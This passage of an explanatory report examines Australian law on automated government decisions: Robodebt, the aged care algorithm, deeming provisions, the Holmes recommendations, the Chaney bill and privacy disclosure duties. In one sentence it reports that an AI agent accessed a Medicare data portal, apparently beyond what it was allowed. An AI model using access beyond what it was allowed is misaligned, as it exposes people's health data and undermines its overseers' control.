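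DEWR stopped its unlawful cancellations sooner than DHS stopped averaging, but no outside body prompted it to. Its lawyers found the problem by chance, and the Ombudsman heard about it almost five months after DEWR paused the cancellations.

Critics of the aged care tool had an advantage over people with Robodebts, many of whom did not know that DHS had used averaging because their debt notices did not explain it. Assessors knew exactly what they could not do, and could compare the tool's results with their own judgment. The issue reached Parliament within about three months, and the Ombudsman reported within a year of the launch. He stated the legal problem plainly in both of these investigations, whereas his predecessor in 2017 had not said whether averaging was lawful.

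Some of Robodebt's failures recurred. DHS had told the Ombudsman's staff in 2017 that it had automated the debt calculation without changing the method, and DEWR assumed in 2021 that changing the Act would not change its process. Neither agency's officials asked what the law required at each step of the program. The aged care tool, like Robodebt, left people to discover and challenge results that the responsible agency had not adequately explained.

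Earlier criticism did not lead to an earlier remedy in aged care. DEWR could correct its practice by following the existing law, and its secretary had the power to order a pause. The aged care rules, by contrast, made the algorithm's result the legal outcome, so restoring the assessors' judgment required a new law, and the government that had removed that judgment controlled the House.

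## Statutes that let a computer decide, and the proposed general law

The aged care rules are unusual in giving officials no way to change an algorithm's result. Under most Australian laws on automated decisions, an agency may use a program, and the result counts as the decision of a named official or body. In 2024 the Attorney-General's Department counted 46 Acts that authorise automated decisions in some form. Parliament passed them one at a time over more than two decades, and they differ in what they cover and what protection they give.

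### Three provisions

Since 2001, section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 has treated decisions made by computer programs as the secretary's own. It covers any decision the secretary may make under social security law, whether it takes simple arithmetic or difficult judgment, so long as the program is under the secretary's control. The section does not require anyone to test the program, tell people about it or correct its mistakes.

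Section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011 likewise attributes a computer program's decisions to the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the corporation that registers business names. Registering business names suits automation better than most welfare decisions do, since a program can compare a proposed name with those already on the register.

A newer example is the Telecommunications Amendment (SMS Sender ID Register) Act 2024. It created a register of the names that appear at the top of text messages in place of a phone number, to make it harder for scammers to pose as a bank or government agency. Under section 484K(5), the chair of the communications regulator must state on its website that it has arranged for automated decisions, and which provisions they fall under. The Attorney-General's Department cites the Act as having a more complete set of safeguards.

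### What deeming settles

The majority in *Pintarich* found no decision about the taxpayer's interest because no official had reached a conclusion on it. Under a deeming provision, no official has to. If a program operating under section 6A calculates that the woman with the café job owes $3,000, the law treats the secretary as having made that decision. The woman can seek review, and the agency cannot argue that nobody made a decision.

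But the provision covers only decisions that a program makes, which it treats as the secretary's. The computer in *Pintarich* assembled a letter but made no decision, so a clause worded like section 6A might not have helped Mr Pintarich. Treating a decision as the secretary's also does not change the conditions for making it lawfully. Section 6A was in force throughout Robodebt, but it did not make debts based on averaged income valid.

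It is less clear whether section 6A can also deem the secretary to have held a state of mind. Many powers depend on the secretary being "satisfied" of something, and the section mentions only decisions. Arguably, Parliament must have meant the program's output to count as the secretary's satisfaction, because the section would otherwise have little effect on a large part of social security law. However, courts tend not to extend a legal fiction further than its purpose requires, and treating a result as the secretary's does not show that anyone weighed the evidence.

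A 2026 bill to change the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disability, would let computers make "evaluative determinations", according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The bill defines these to include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgment and forming a state of mind. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that the bill needed much better safeguards against incorrect or unlawful decisions and would make automated decisions harder to review.

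### What it leaves open

A deeming provision identifies whose decision a person can challenge, but not who was at fault. The secretary may never have heard of the person affected, or understood the program. A court can still set the decision aside, but findings by the NACC and the public service inquiry, and liability for misfeasance, depend on what a particular person knew or intended. When the fault is in the code, there may be no one with that knowledge or intent.

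Giving reasons is a second difficulty. A person who can challenge a decision in the Tribunal or under the ADJR Act can generally ask for a written statement of reasons. Deeming preserves that right when a computer decides. If the program follows fixed rules, the agency can set out the facts it used and the rule it applied. In Robodebt, an honest statement would have shown that DHS had divided the recipient's annual pay by 26. The Attorney-General's Department acknowledges that even the programmers of a machine-learning system may be unable to explain a specific result.

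The older provisions also say little about whether an official may replace a bad automated decision with a better one. The department set out three versions of such a power:

- replacing an incorrect decision with the only correct one, which suits decisions with a single right answer
- replacing an undesirable decision with a preferable one, which suits decisions that involve judgment
- replacing a decision only when the new one is better for the person

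If the program tells the woman she owes $400 when she actually owes $3,000, the first power would let an official raise the debt, and the third would not. The third protects people who relied on the agency, at some public expense. The department also noted that some Acts already soften the effect of official mistakes, for example by requiring an agency to waive an overpayment that someone received in good faith and could not repay without severe hardship. A general rule of that kind might have helped Pintarich, who borrowed money relying on a letter the tax office disowned.

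Most existing laws do not require an official to substitute a new decision, even after finding an error. The department suggested requiring officials to at least consider doing so.

### The drafting office's guidance

The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the government's bills, publishes the current advice to agencies that want such a provision. Its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) was last updated on 5 March 2026. The office's view is that a system needs express legislative authority if the system itself makes a decision under legislation. An agency must consult the Attorney-General's Department before asking for a draft.

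The note separates decisions on objective criteria from those that call for judgment, such as whether someone is a fit and proper person, whether they have made reasonable efforts, or whether something is in the public interest. It warns that Senate committees will look for programs that apply fixed criteria where the law requires attention to the individual case.

The office also wants each provision to nominate, by position or title, a natural person who has ultimate responsibility, with the computer's decision "taken to be made by the nominated person". But its list of suitable nominees ends with "the entity itself", for agencies that have separate legal personality, such as ASIC, and a corporation is not a natural person.

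Agencies can avoid the need for statutory authority by having an official give final approval. The Attorney-General's Department describes a system that recommends a decision, which an officer then approves without significant analysis. That approval may satisfy the mental-process test, in which case no deeming provision is needed. The department accepted that some automated steps affect the outcome so much that they may need the same safeguards as a fully automated decision.

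In an earlier version of the note, the *Instructor Guidance Note* (2025), dated 7 November, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel expected officials to have a power to substitute the correct or preferable decision. It recommended a duty to notify each person that a computer had made the decision about them. It also recommended publishing which decisions a system could make and how the agency checked its quality. The March note leaves all this out. It tells agencies to expect transparency requirements and safeguards, but refers them to the Attorney-General's Department for the details.

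The department may simply have been revising its requirements. But the public now has less guidance for checking whether a new bill meets the government's standards. The notes were never binding, and the office describes them as a starting point for agencies, not as official policy.

### What Holmes recommended

In Recommendation 17.1, the Robodebt royal commission said the government "should consider legislative reform" to create a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. The framework would include paths to review, plain-language explanations and open business rules, all of which the Ombudsman later expected of the health department.

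In Recommendation 17.2, the Robodebt Royal Commission said the Commonwealth should consider creating an audit body, or expanding an existing one, to check the technical aspects, fairness and ease of use of automated systems.

The recommendations ask the government only to "consider" a law and an audit body, so accepting both in 2023 did not commit it to creating either. The three features in 17.1 are more definite and mostly need no legislation. For example, a department can publish its business rules whenever it likes.

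The Attorney-General's Department was concerned that publishing the rules might help fraudsters design claims that pass and reveal security weaknesses to attackers, and that some rules may belong to commercial suppliers. It suggested that agencies could publish principles or case studies where the full rules were unsuitable. These concerns matter for a system that detects identity fraud, but much less for one that calculates a benefit, because the formula is already in the Act. If DHS had published the averaging rule in 2016, a welfare lawyer could have spotted the mistake quickly, and it is hard to see what a fraudster would have gained.

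### Consultation and announcement

The department consulted on a framework from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025. Its paper covered risk assessment before launch, regular audits, notices to people affected, referral to a human and rights of review. The government would consider the recommended audit body in light of the framework, so any delay to the recommended framework would also delay the audit body.

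The Attorney-General's Department published the results that August in *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). It had received 41 submissions and 20 survey responses, and held eight roundtables. Eighteen of the 20 people surveyed thought it very important to be able to ask for a review, and the other two did not answer. Seventeen thought it very important that a human could fix an error. Twenty volunteers are not a representative sample of the public, but the same concerns about awareness, explanations and review came up in the submissions and roundtables.

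In November 2025 the drafting office said the department was still developing legislation. The standard provisions would apply when another Act or a legislative instrument triggered them. The Regulatory Powers (Standard Provisions) Act 2014 works the same way, supplying enforcement powers for other Acts to adopt.

In July 2026 the government named automated decision-making in its own agencies as one of five priorities for AI safety. Carolino (2026), in *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care*, groups it with privacy and workplace safety. iTnews reported that the Attorney-General would lead development of a framework. Her department had already been leading that work for at least 20 months, so the announcement was mainly a restatement.

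In September a spokesperson for Attorney-General Michelle Rowland said that consultations were continuing so that the framework would be "appropriate, effective, and durable". The government appears not to have introduced a bill by the start of December 2026.

The government has separately proposed an AI safety regulator, after an AI agent accessed a Medicare data portal, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. The regulator could carry out recommendation 17.2 only if its powers covered ordinary software. Robodebt and the aged care algorithm both applied fixed rules, so a regulator limited to machine learning would have had no power over either.

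### The Chaney bill

Kate Chaney, an independent MP from Perth, introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill on 7 September 2026. Monique Ryan, who had earlier asked about "robo aged care", seconded it. *Automated Decision-Making in Government* (Chaney, 2026), the policy paper behind the bill, had proposed a mandatory framework with lighter duties for lower risks.

The bill's main provisions, as set out in the computer-written summary on OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), compare with Holmes's recommendations as follows:

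| Holmes's recommendation | Chaney's bill | Government's position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 17.1: consider a consistent legal framework | One mandatory framework for significant automated action by federal bodies | Developing its own |
| 17.1: a clear path to review | Preserves existing routes to review | Depends on each Act |
| 17.1: plain-language explanation on websites | Public register of systems, plus notice and an explanation to each person affected | Duty to mention automation in privacy policies from 10 December |
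| 17.1: business rules and algorithms open to experts | Register and audits; the summary lists no duty to publish rules | No general duty |
| 17.2: consider a body to monitor and audit | Gives the Ombudsman review and audit functions | Waiting for the framework |

The bill also goes beyond the recommendations. It would require a risk assessment before an agency automates, and a human override for high-risk systems. It would forbid agencies from automating discretionary judgments, with some exceptions. It would not itself authorise any automation, so agencies would still need provisions such as section 6A.

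The general law's likely effect differs between the schemes already described. The override would address the central complaint about the aged care tool if the general law prevailed over the aged care rules. The ban on automating discretion would have covered the cancellation of jobseekers' payments, but DEWR did not realise in 2022 that Parliament had given it a discretion, so it would not have realised that the ban applied. A risk assessment in 2018, when the software was new, would have found no problem because the law still said "must". To catch the error, the agency would have to repeat the assessment whenever the law changed.

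For Robodebt, a ban on unlawful automation would have added little, because DHS was already breaking the law. The notice and explanation would have mattered more, because recipients would have learned that a computer had spread their annual income evenly, and some would have recognised that this was wrong. An Ombudsman with a standing duty to audit might also have asked for the legal advice in 2015 or 2016, before the complaints began, although an agency can mislead an Ombudsman who has the power to ask, as happened in the 2017 investigation.

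Kate Chaney called the government's promised fix for aged care "damage control" in a statement on her website, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), because it would apply only to "clearly incorrect" results and to no other program. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reported support from the Council on the Ageing and the Australian Federation of Disability Organisations, whose members worry about automated assessments in the NDIS. Chaney told the House that the government had accepted the two recommendations but not implemented them. The criticism is fair, though the government can reply that it agreed only to consider a law and is still doing so.

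The bill is unlikely to pass. According to Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026), the Labor government, which has a majority in the House, is not expected to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards. The bill reached its second reading on the day she introduced it and was still before Parliament in late November. OPAX lists five other bills she has sponsored since 2023, four of which have dropped off the House's agenda.

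### The privacy-policy duty

From 10 December 2026, under amendments to the Privacy Act that Parliament passed in 2024, organisations and federal agencies must state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their programs use in automated decisions, and what kinds of decisions those programs make or contribute to. The duty applies when a decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. *Transparency in automated decision-making*, a guide by the law firm Hamilton Locke, counts decisions about eligibility for benefits among these, whether the effect is good or bad.

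The duty applies where a program decides alone and where it does something "substantially and directly related" to a decision that a person makes. Clyde & Co's *Key Privacy Reforms* (2024), citing the government's explanatory memorandum, explains that "substantially" means the program is a key factor in the person's decision and "directly" means it has a clear connection with that decision. A system would therefore still be covered if an officer merely approved its recommendations. The software need not involve AI. According to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Automated decision making*, even a spreadsheet may count, depending on how an organisation uses it.

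But the required disclosure is brief. Had the duty existed in 2016, DHS could have complied by writing that it used tax office records and people's reported earnings in programs that helped decide whether it had overpaid them. This would have been true, and would have told recipients less than the letters they were already receiving. DHS would not have had to mention:

- that it averaged annual income across fortnights
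- that staff no longer asked employers for pay records
- that the average would apply to people who did not reply
- that DSS had advised in 2014 that the method was inconsistent with the Act

The Attorney-General's Department did not expect policies to include confidential details about how agencies detect wrongdoing, and DHS might well have said that its compliance program involved such details. Recipients would also have had to look for the information in a general policy, because the duty does not require a notice with each decision.

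The disclosure could still help journalists, researchers and community lawyers, who would at least know which agencies to ask. Agencies have a poor record of disclosure, although freedom of information law already requires most of them to publish information they use to make decisions affecting the public. In January 2026 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the privacy and information regulator, published a review of the websites of 23 agencies that the law authorises to automate decisions. iTnews reports that four disclosed that they did so, nine mentioned the subject without confirming it, and none published its guidelines. Some of the 19 agencies that did not disclose automation may not use it, so the review does not prove that all of them were hiding something.

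In 2026 the regulator, the OAIC, was still working out what a good disclosure looks like. Its *ADM Issues Paper* (2026), published in May, asked about the duty's scope, the form of disclosure and the use of other companies' systems.

A stronger right would let people ask for meaningful information about how an agency reached an automated decision about them. The government agreed to this in response to an earlier review of the Privacy Act. A person who received a Robodebt notice could have used it to learn about averaging without first appealing. On 31 August 2026 the government released draft legislation for its next round of privacy reforms. The Attorney-General's Department's *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (2026) lists a fairness test for collecting data, a right to have data erased, stricter consent standards and limits on selling data, but the list does not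 include automated decisions.

### One statute or many

The best argument for a general statute is that the existing law is inconsistent. A business applying to put its name on text messages has a published notice that a computer may decide, whereas section 6A gives no such protection to someone who depends on a benefit to pay the rent. The difference reflects when Parliament passed each provision rather than deliberate design. A general statute would also give courts and the Tribunal one text to interpret instead of 46, and make it harder for agencies to claim they did not know what the law required.

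When schemes are reformed one at a time, reform also tends to come after the harm, as it did in aged care. Chaney argues that people affected by a less prominent system should not have to wait until their case makes headlines.

One argument for separate rules is that automated decisions vary widely. Airport gates that check passports and software that approves noise certificates for drones are both automated, and few people would want a letter explaining either decision. The Attorney-General's Department pointed out that when the law allows only one answer, sending every adverse result to an officer just adds cost and delay. Acts also differ in how they backdate corrected decisions and in which reviews they offer, so a uniform rule would need adjusting for each. Eleven of the 20 people in the department's survey thought agencies should be able to adapt their rules, while seven wanted the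 same rules for all.

A general statute can address most of this by setting stricter requirements for riskier systems, as Chaney proposes. The difficulty is deciding who judges the risk. DHS maintained that it had only automated an existing method, so it would probably have classified Robodebt as low-risk data matching. If agencies classify their own systems, the statute would be weakest where an agency has misunderstood its system. It would be better to classify systems by their possible effect on a person, such as losing a payment or owing a debt, because agencies have less room to argue about that.

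Whether the rules apply automatically matters just as much. Under the government's plan, as the drafting office described it in November 2025, the standard provisions would bind an agency only when another law triggered them. The government could then pass a general statute and leave section 6A unchanged until Parliament also amended the social security law. Chaney's bill would apply to existing systems without that second step. This is its main advantage over that plan, and probably the main reason agencies would find it expensive.

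Neither version could bind a later Parliament. If a general law forbade automating discretionary judgments, the NDIS bill could still have expressly allowed it. But the government would have had to ask Parliament for an exemption from its own standard, and explain why people with disability should have less protection than everyone else.
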